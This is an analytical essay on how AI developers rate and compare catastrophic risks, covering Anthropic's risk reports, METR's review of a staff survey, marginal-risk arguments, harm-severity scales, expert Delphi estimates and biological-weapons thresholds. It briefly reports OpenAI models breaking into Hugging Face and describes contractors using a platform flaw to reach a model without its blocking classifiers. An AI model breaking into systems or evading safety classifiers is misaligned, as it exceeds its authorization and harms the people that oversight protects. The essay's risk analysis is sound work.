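The decision was contested inside Anthropic, according to a review by a copy of the company's model Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the copy access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The review found the section largely faithful to the record, but criticized one part as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic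 called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the section. The model can't replace an independent reviewer, because Anthropic built it and the assessment is partly about it, but it can read far more internal material in 24 minutes than an outsider could.

### What "low" means without a number

Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions, and he would lean towards "medium" himself. He and Anthropic may disagree about the facts, or only about which label to use.

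The ratings in the February report are also hard to interpret. Anthropic rated automated research "very low", known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell how much higher "very low but not negligible" is than "very low", or whether the uncertainty about novel weapons is large enough that the risk could be high.

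The report does indicate the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose, using invented figures, that this likelihood is 2% and sabotage would raise it to 3%. If the chance of such sabotage is one in 100, it adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Many people would call that low. But if the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths, which few people would call low for a commercial product. Two assessors could therefore agree on every figure and still describe the risk differently, because one is thinking about the probability and the other about the expected deaths.

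Ratings in words allow some comparison over time. The move from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic became more worried. A company that can't justify a number may also be right not to publish one. But readers can't add a "low" to a "somewhat low", or check whether a new safeguard was enough to bring a rating back down.

### The classifiers that were not running

The February rating for known weapons relied partly on the blocking classifiers, but they were switched off for a large group of users. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

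The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of them.

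When it discovered the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. The results were:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

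That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest on the transcripts most likely to come from an attacker. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to gain access to the model would have produced transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If eight of those 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all eight about half the time. A company this size could have read the other 348 with modest effort.

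Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. It acknowledges that the first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that finding this gap makes other unknown gaps more likely. The possibility of other gaps matters more for future ratings. The classifiers may have been as hard to fool as Anthropic thought, but the February rating also assumed that they were running and that staff had vetted everyone who was exempt from them.

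The same platforms also had a flaw that a few contractors used to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. An outsider told Anthropic about the flaw in April 2026. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took model weights or customer data. A quick response limits the harm from such a flaw, but only after somebody reports it.

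### METR's review of a survey of 16 people

Outside reviewers can check the reasoning behind a rating even if they can't inspect every safeguard. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated by then, so Anthropic based the conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic had already conceded on its policy's update page (2026) that ruling out the threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

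The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had unanimous support for concluding that the model could not replace such a researcher, even though none of them believed that.

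Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel obliged to give the less alarming answer when a colleague follows up. Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. Staff could also see from the survey's title and wording that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out, and they were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

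Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so Anthropic could say only that 15 of them put the chance below 50%. METR called this a significant issue in its original review (2026).

METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Even if a model can't replace researchers, it could greatly speed up their work by doing all the engineering and experiments while people choose the research direction. METR agreed that the model couldn't fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low.

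METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the report. METR had its own test results, and the model had been on the market for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the original decision had adequate support.

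Anthropic's response is known mainly from the revisions that METR expected it to make. METR assumed Anthropic would correct the statement about the survey, so it published an updated review without that criticism. The other significant criticisms remained. By August, Anthropic was using broader evidence. Mowshowitz describes a test of whether models can diagnose the causes of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. The company also estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which partly answers METR's point about acceleration.

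Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but it didn't use it and didn't remove anything from the review. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact only sensitive information. Until that change is made, readers can't know whether a company has blocked a harsher review.

### Marginal-risk arguments

All the judgements so far concern absolute risk, which is what remains after safeguards, whatever other companies do. A developer can also argue from marginal risk, the amount its release adds to the risk from systems that are already available. With invented figures, suppose criminals without AI would carry out 10 successful attacks on clinics a year. Two companies already sell models that help with such attacks, and a third wants to release a similar one. Its argument would go like this:

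1. With the existing models on the market, criminals carry out 100 attacks a year.
2. With the third model as well, they would carry out 103.
3. The marginal risk is therefore 3 attacks a year, even though the model would enable far more if it were the only one available.
4. The benefits of the release are worth 3 attacks a year.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now argues for considering marginal risk because, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, the third company would prevent 3 attacks by pausing but might lose the chance to develop a safeguard that would have prevented 50.

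In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends the change. Anthropic could always revise its commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, but many readers thought it had promised to pause even if competitors didn't. The person who led the rewrite acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for this misunderstanding.

But every developer can make the same argument. If either of the existing companies withdrew its model, criminals would switch to the other two, so each of the three can truthfully claim a marginal risk of about 3 attacks, even though their models together account for 93. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a version of this argument. It allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and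 that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If two companies have such rules, a lapse by one can give the other a reason to lower its standard.

The argument also treats competitors' behaviour as fixed. A powerful release can make rivals hurry, and a public pause might make regulation more likely. Developers can't measure either effect well, and a company that wants to release has a reason to assume its pause would achieve nothing. The company may also not know how strong its rivals' safeguards are, as Anthropic acknowledges.

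Anthropic has adopted several rules that make the argument harder to abuse. Under one of them, it must state the absolute risk even when it thinks its own contribution is small. In the February report, it did this by considering how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that applied this test to the clinics would have to report something like the 93 attacks instead of the 3.

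If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its policy requires it to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, not just the two executives. Anthropic has also promised to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, since a pause would not then let a less careful developer take the lead.

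The extra approval is useful because it takes the decision away from the people most involved in the release. But whether it is required depends on the executives' own assessment. If they rate the absolute risk as low, they don't need a marginal-risk argument and can approve the report themselves. Anthropic has not defined "low" with a number, so there is no fixed threshold above which the decision passes to the board and the Trust.

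## Ranking different kinds of harm against each other

Anthropic's Risk Reports rate each threat separately, but the company has one staff and one budget for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten testers and six weeks before a launch, or 60 person-weeks of work. A proper study of help with biological weapons would take 40 person-weeks, a study of cyberattacks 30, and a study of discrimination 15. The total is 85, so the developer has to shrink or drop at least one study, and dropping one means deciding that the harm it covers can wait.

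The same choice arises when comparing the tests themselves. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) weighs the burden of an evaluation against what it reveals. It concludes that no single metric can make this comparison, because an evaluation may be informative about some dimensions of risk and unreliable about others.

A bigger budget wouldn't remove the problem either, because safeguards often reduce one harm but increase another. The pharmacy could ask every customer for proof of age before its chatbot recommends a dose. Fewer children would get adult doses, but the pharmacy would then hold a database linking names to illnesses, which somebody could steal. To decide whether the age check should be a condition of release, the pharmacy has to weigh overdoses against leaked medical records.

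### Why there is no natural unit

People can count deaths and dollars, but one doesn't convert into the other. Discrimination is harder to count. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her sex and she finds a better job the following week, she has lost almost no money, but the employer has still wronged her. If people stop trusting a court, much of the harm comes later, when they settle disputes in worse ways.

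CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* notes that tangible harms are easier to detect than intangible ones, and that data on them is more consistent and less noisy. A developer that ranks risks by the strength of its evidence will therefore tend to put injuries and financial losses first, even if other harms matter more.

The EU's AI Act requires different kinds of harm to be compared, because it applies its formula for risk, probability combined with severity, to fundamental rights such as dignity and a fair trial. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026) think the value of a right can be measured without contradiction, though they acknowledge that one could argue otherwise. On their reading, the Act first weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, and then weighs the benefit of regulating the system against the burden. This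 explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, since the intrusion is much the same but the purpose matters more. Their reading doesn't give developers a way to do the calculation, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for it.

### Common harm scales

The usual solution is a scale with the same levels for every kind of harm. CSET's categories are the basis for several of these, including one with five levels and ten kinds of harm. Four of the ten are shown here, in shortened form:

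| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
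| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, toxic content, violations of human rights and loss of privacy.

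Each row contains a value judgement. Interference in an election is on the same level as a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover is level with a loss of $100 million, which a large company might easily survive. Few people would defend those pairings if asked directly. The scale is still useful for ranking harms of one kind, because nearly everyone agrees that voter suppression is worse than a slight irregularity.

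The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a similar scale covering 13 kinds of harm, adding psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge, and child sexual exploitation. A language model reads reports of each incident and assigns the levels. Because the tracker scores one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

### How the 2026 Delphi study worked

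Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

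The team invited people from a database it had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and let people nominate themselves through a public form. It could track responses for the first two channels, through which 163 of the 826 people invited took part. Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

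The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated severity only in domains they said they knew about, so the number of experts per domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each domain, experts divided 100 points among the five levels based on how likely they thought each was by 2030, so 10 points for "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the most severe. A risk that could cause five kinds of severe harm could therefore score the same as a risk that could cause only one.

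Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. Because the team deliberately kept the second description short, experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

### What the experts answered

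Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

| Domain | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval for that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
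| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within this table means very little, because 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The ranking also depends on the column used. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for competitive dynamics or false information, yet environmental harm isn't in the top five for average severity.

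The two columns disagree because the average treats the severity levels as evenly spaced. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each number by its probability. Suppose one risk will certainly cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both average 3.0, though the first would kill at most 99 people and the second might kill over a million. Risk matrices have the same problem with ordinal scores. For anyone worried about the worst outcomes, the chance of catastrophic harm is the more informative column.

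Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every domain by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five domains still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality. The chance fell most for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, which went from about 17% to 7%. No domain fell below 5%.

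Experts mostly agreed that harm was likely but disagreed about how severe it could be. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, compared with an average of about 14%. Some thought AI was unlikely to pursue its own goals but that the result could be catastrophic very quickly if it did, while others thought current kinds of systems couldn't have goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment and power centralisation. The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual estimates, which could be much wider.

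The team also asked everyone to pick up to three domains that worried them most, including domains outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. People may have been thinking of harms that the scale doesn't capture well, or they may know less about risks outside their own field.

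### What the estimates can support

These experts rated only their own subjects, and people who study a danger tend to think it is more likely than others do. Those who nominated themselves may also have been especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that in earlier research domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters did. They say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because an estimate of 10% would be within an order of magnitude of a true figure of 1%.

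"Catastrophic" also covers more than most readers would expect. One expert wrote that AI-assisted fraud already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion over five years. On that reading, a lot of ordinary crime worldwide counts as a catastrophe. The team had already raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some risks cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left a gap in the scale, and another expert asked where to put a loss between those two amounts.

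It is also unclear how much of the harm experts attributed to AI. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered every source of risk. If they would barely change, AI may have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. His question is fair, especially for cyberattacks and environmental harm, where some experts pointed to damage that was already severe.

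The MIT domains overlap, so the two highest probabilities, for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, may partly describe the same event. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if a single event would set off all 18. The study provides no way to distinguish between these cases.

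The scale's ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems, so the team told experts rating AI welfare risks to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and the team left the AI welfare results out of its main figures.

Despite these problems, the estimates are a good reason to check what a developer has left off its list. Power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm all stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none is among the risks for which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set capability thresholds. But the study doesn't show how much one company's release would change a risk, or what it would cost to reduce it. A developer might do more good by halving a 6% chance of catastrophe than by working on a 20% chance it can barely affect. The experts also answered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and might answer differently now.

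### Exchange rates between harms

Any scale that puts deaths and money at the same level implies an exchange rate between them. In the Delphi study, the "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million. The implied value of a life is therefore ten times lower at the catastrophic level. The team surely didn't intend this, and it warned that its levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

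*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) collects two official definitions, from New York's RAISE Act and the UK's National Protective Security Authority. Together with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, again reading "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as 200 billion, they give these rates:

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied rate per death |
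|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| UK authority, "severe" | About 100 | £1 billion | About £10 million |
| RAISE Act, "catastrophic" | 50, including severe injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, "severe" | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

If a developer used these thresholds to rank risks, the monetary value it placed on a life would differ by a factor of a thousand depending on the document. The documents aren't meant to set such a value, though, and each threshold applies if either number is reached.

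Suppose risk X has expected losses of 10 deaths and $50 million, and risk Y of 1 death and $500 million. If v is the weight of one death in millions of dollars, the totals are:

X = 10v + 50

Y = v + 500

The two risks are equal when 9v = 450, so v = 50. Y ranks higher if a death counts for less than $50 million, and X if it counts for more. At the RAISE Act's rate of $20 million per death, X totals $250 million and Y $520 million. At OpenAI's rate of $100 million, X totals $1,050 million and Y $600 million. Two assessors who agree on the deaths and financial damage from each risk could therefore still rank the risks in opposite orders, and more testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

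Adding a third kind of harm requires another weight. If Y would also lead employers to reject 20,000 qualified women, Y ranks first again even at OpenAI's rate once each rejection counts for more than $22,500.

Economists often base the weight they give a death on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. But richer people can pay more, so a developer that used a separate figure for each country would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. It is also hard to imagine a similar calculation for a loss of trust in the courts.

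Wisakanto and colleagues define six levels of harm, starting from numbers of deaths and converting them into equivalent amounts of other harms, such as financial damage and lost jobs. They at least make these conversions openly, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it.

### Alternatives to a single scale

A developer can avoid exchange rates between harms by setting a separate limit for each kind. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports severity scales for particular sectors or types of harm, which would suit this approach. Suppose the limits are 5 expected deaths and $200 million. If risk X exceeds the first limit and risk Y the second, the developer can't release the system until it has reduced both. This rule is clear, and it doesn't let financial savings excuse extra deaths. But if the developer can work on only one risk this month,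 the limits don't help it choose which. They also allow 4.9 expected deaths but not 5.1, despite the small difference, and whoever chose the two limits probably had some exchange rate in mind.

Another approach gives priority to harm that nobody can undo. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) counts irreversibility and duration as parts of severity. Putting irreversible harm first makes sense for extinction or death, but a strict rule would rank small permanent harms too high. Suppose one fault would reveal a single customer's embarrassing purchase, and another would stop 100,000 people's welfare payments for three months before the government paid them back. The strict rule would rank the first fault as worse because nobody can undo the disclosure. Harms that seem reversible also often aren't fully so, since repaying the missed welfare payments wouldn't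 return a home to somebody who had been evicted. Irreversibility therefore works better as one factor that raises severity than as a rule that overrides all the others.

Worst-case rules rank risks by the worst outcome each could lead to, ignoring how likely it is. They are attractive when nobody trusts the probability estimates, which is often the case for new AI systems. But suppose one risk has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people, and another will almost certainly kill 500. A worst-case rule ranks the first risk higher, although its expected toll is a thousandth of a death. An imaginative assessor can also describe a path from almost any powerful model to human extinction, and then every risk ranks equally. A developer could ignore scenarios below a minimum probability, but it would then need rough estimates of the probabilities it was trying to do without.

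The last option is to let the people affected choose the weights. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, makes this easier by keeping measurement and weighting apart. It scores a model on four dimensions of harm, each from 0 to 1, and leaves the weights to whoever uses the results. A simplified example with two dimensions and invented scores shows the effect:

| | Discrimination | False information | Total with job applicants' weights (80:20) | Total with patients' weights (20:80) |
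|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

If job applicants prefer model A and patients prefer model B, a developer that can release only one still has to decide whose ranking of the harms counts. A vote could let a large group that suffers little outvote a small one that suffers a lot, and for a risk such as an epidemic, the affected people include everyone alive. Still, consulting affected people has an advantage over the other approaches, because they can correct a developer that has misunderstood what the harm is like to live with.

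Separate limits for each kind of harm seem the best starting point for a release decision, because the developer can set them in advance and outsiders can check them. The developer also needs weights of some kind to divide a budget among risks that are all within the limits, or all above them.

### What averages hide

Even with agreed weights for each kind of harm, a total doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 qualified applicants, or 2%. It might reject 2% of every group, or it might reject 90 of 9,000 applicants from a majority (1%) and 110 of 1,000 from a minority (11%). A scale that counts wrongful rejections gives both cases the same score.

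One expert in the Delphi study made a similar point about money. If 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, the loss is $10 million, which counts as "substantial" even if everyone else gains from cheaper art. A calculation of net benefit could rate the same event as an improvement. The designers would be right to object to that rating, but counting only their losses would make almost any useful invention look harmful.

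*AI Harmonics* (2025) tries to measure how harm is spread by counting how many of nine groups of people experience each level of severity. Its index was highest for political and economic harm, at 0.85, and lowest for financial and business harm, at 0.51, which was spread more evenly. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the inequality measures economists use for incomes to several dimensions of harm at once. Both methods can use ordered levels without converting them into dollars. However, the *AI Harmonics* index makes evenly spread harms look less critical, though an epidemic would be no less disastrous if it struck every group equally. A measure of concentration is therefore more useful alongside a measure of total harm than as a replacement for it.

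The concentration of harm also affects incentives. The Delphi experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, but only minimally or moderately responsible for addressing it. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and to the developers of general-purpose models, whom they rated as less vulnerable. A company that decides how much weight to give each harm will therefore usually suffer less from those harms than users and the public.

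Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who control how risk is measured use that control to get their systems into a lower legal category. Choosing how much weight each harm gets would be an easy way to do this. A developer whose system discriminates but rarely injures anyone could give discrimination a low weight and report a low total without falsifying any test results. Developers could make this harder by fixing the weights before testing and publishing the figure for each harm next to the total. Applicants, patients or a regulator could then redo the ranking with their own weights.

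## Comparing assessments between developers and kinds of systems

Even if two developers gave every kind of harm the same weight and published all their figures, readers could compare their assessments only if both used words in the same way. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both use the labels "High" and "Critical" for biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Microsoft's definitions. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model only High, because it reserves Critical for new kinds of weapon and for models that can make a biological weapon without human help.

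### Biological-weapons thresholds side by side

To compare thresholds, a reader needs to know who gets the help, how much help the model gives, what the developer compares that help with, and what harm it has in mind. The table covers the current documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Type of help | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (Tier 2) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful assistance | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
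| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science | Significant help | None stated | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it |
| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, Critical (Tier 3) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enabling the expert, or doing the whole job | None stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a biological one made without human help |
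| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replacing one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for helping less skilled people look almost identical, but only OpenAI states a baseline year, 2021. For new weapons, only Anthropic states one, 2023. A reader therefore can't tell whether the two companies would use the same baseline for either danger.

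The choice of baseline can matter more than the test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices who use a new model succeed at a set of laboratory tasks 12% of the time:

| What novices use instead | Success rate | How the new model compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 6 times as high |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 4% | 3 times as high |
| Best models already on sale | 10% | 1.2 times as high |

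All three comparisons are correct, but a sixfold increase, unlike a 20% increase, sounds like a reason to hold the model back.

Google's baseline is close to OpenAI's but differs in two ways. People in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year, could already use GPT-3, an early language model that wouldn't exist in Google's baseline of a world without generative AI. And if Google removes only generative AI, its hypothetical attacker still has the laboratory equipment and published research of 2026.

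When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may also compare the model with other public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk likely to be low. In the example, Google could find a sixfold increase when it tests the model and an increase of only a fifth when it decides on release.

Comparing models with an old baseline shows how small increases add up. If every developer instead compared its model with the best one already on sale, five releases in a row could each raise novices' success rate by a fifth, and every developer would report a modest change. Together, the five releases would raise the rate to about two and a half times its original level (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). But an old baseline becomes harder to test over time. A researcher who runs a trial in 2026 can stop half the volunteers from using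 AI tools during the trial, but can't undo what they have already learned from using AI.

The companies also describe attackers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their less skilled users by training, while Google describes its attackers by resources. An unemployed virologist has few resources but isn't a novice, while a rich sect without scientists has plenty of money but no expertise. The word "novice" also covers a range of people. Among the policies that METR compared, the one from G42, an Emirati technology company, describes somebody with only introductory biology experience, which is much less than a degree.

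The same test results can also lead to different outcomes. Suppose tests show that a model helps science graduates grow a known pathogen but doesn't help them spread it. The model meets OpenAI's High threshold as literally worded, because the graduates can create the threat. Anthropic could argue either way. Its threshold includes deploying the weapon, which the model doesn't help with, but help with half a task may still be significant help with the whole. Google would have to estimate how much expected harm the model adds.

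None of the three companies puts a number on "meaningful" help, "significant" help or "uplift". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. So when one company reports that its model has reached a threshold for biological weapons and another reports that its model hasn't, readers can't conclude that the first model is more dangerous.

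Thresholds for automated AI research are a little easier to compare, because some contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold includes models that cost up to five times as much as the researchers they replace. Google's top level requires a model that can replace any team of its researchers working on AI capabilities at comparable cost. A model that could do all this work at three times the cost of the staff would reach Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

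The three companies also differ on how much progress must speed up. Anthropic looks for a doubling, and one of OpenAI's signs is a fivefold speed-up since 2024. Google's lower level requires only a "substantial" acceleration from historical rates. A tripling caused by automation would probably meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

### Units of failure in different systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at least make the same kind of product. It is harder to compare a general-purpose model with a hiring classifier, with the perception software in a car, or with a recommender, which is a program that chooses the posts or videos each user sees. These systems fail in different ways, and developers have different evidence about them before release:

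| System | Natural unit of failure | Evidence before release | Missing link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | A qualified applicant wrongly rejected | Results on past applications, second opinions from recruiters | What the rejection costs the applicant |
| Perception system | A person or object missed for long enough to matter | Labelled recordings, simulations, test drives | Whether the miss leads to a collision |
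| Recommender | A harmful pattern of recommendations to one user | Replays of old user records, short trials with a few users | Whether the pattern changes what the user does or feels |
| General-purpose model | A dangerous answer | Benchmarks, red teams, trials with volunteers | How many people act on the answer and succeed |

Suppose a hiring classifier screens 200,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 4,000 people. The developer can estimate this number fairly well by asking several recruiters to reread a random sample of the rejected applications. It knows much less about how much the errors harm people, because one applicant may have another offer within a week while someone else may be out of work for a year.

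The baseline matters here too. If recruiters working without the software would have wrongly rejected 3% of the applicants (6,000), the software reduces wrongful rejections by 2,000. That is a good argument for using it, though recruiters might have hired some of the 4,000 applicants it wrongly rejects.

The usual error rate for perception software can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a car's camera takes 20 pictures a second and the software misses 5% of the pedestrians in them. If the misses are spread evenly, the software misses each pedestrian in one picture a second, which should do little harm. If they are concentrated, it detects 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every picture and never detects the other, who may be wearing dark clothing. The developer can detect this problem by counting pedestrians missed for a full second instead of counting every miss.

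The link between detection errors and harm is also easier to study for cars than for the other systems, because physics determines part of it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second, so engineers can calculate how much braking distance it loses by detecting a pedestrian late. They still have to estimate how often another sensor or the driver would notice the pedestrian in time.

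A recommender may do harm even if no single recommendation looks like a mistake. Suppose 10 million users each see 50 videos a day, and one video in 10,000 promotes starvation diets. The recommender then shows 50,000 such videos a day. It might show one each to 50,000 users who scroll past, or it might show 1,000 users nothing else all day. The total is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to count how many each user sees.

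Even then, a trial of two or three weeks is too short to detect an eating disorder that takes months to develop. Longer records alone can't show whether the recommender contributes to eating disorders, because people who already have one may look for these videos. The developer could randomly assign users to different versions of the recommender and compare the results, but that means deliberately continuing to show some people the version it suspects of causing harm.

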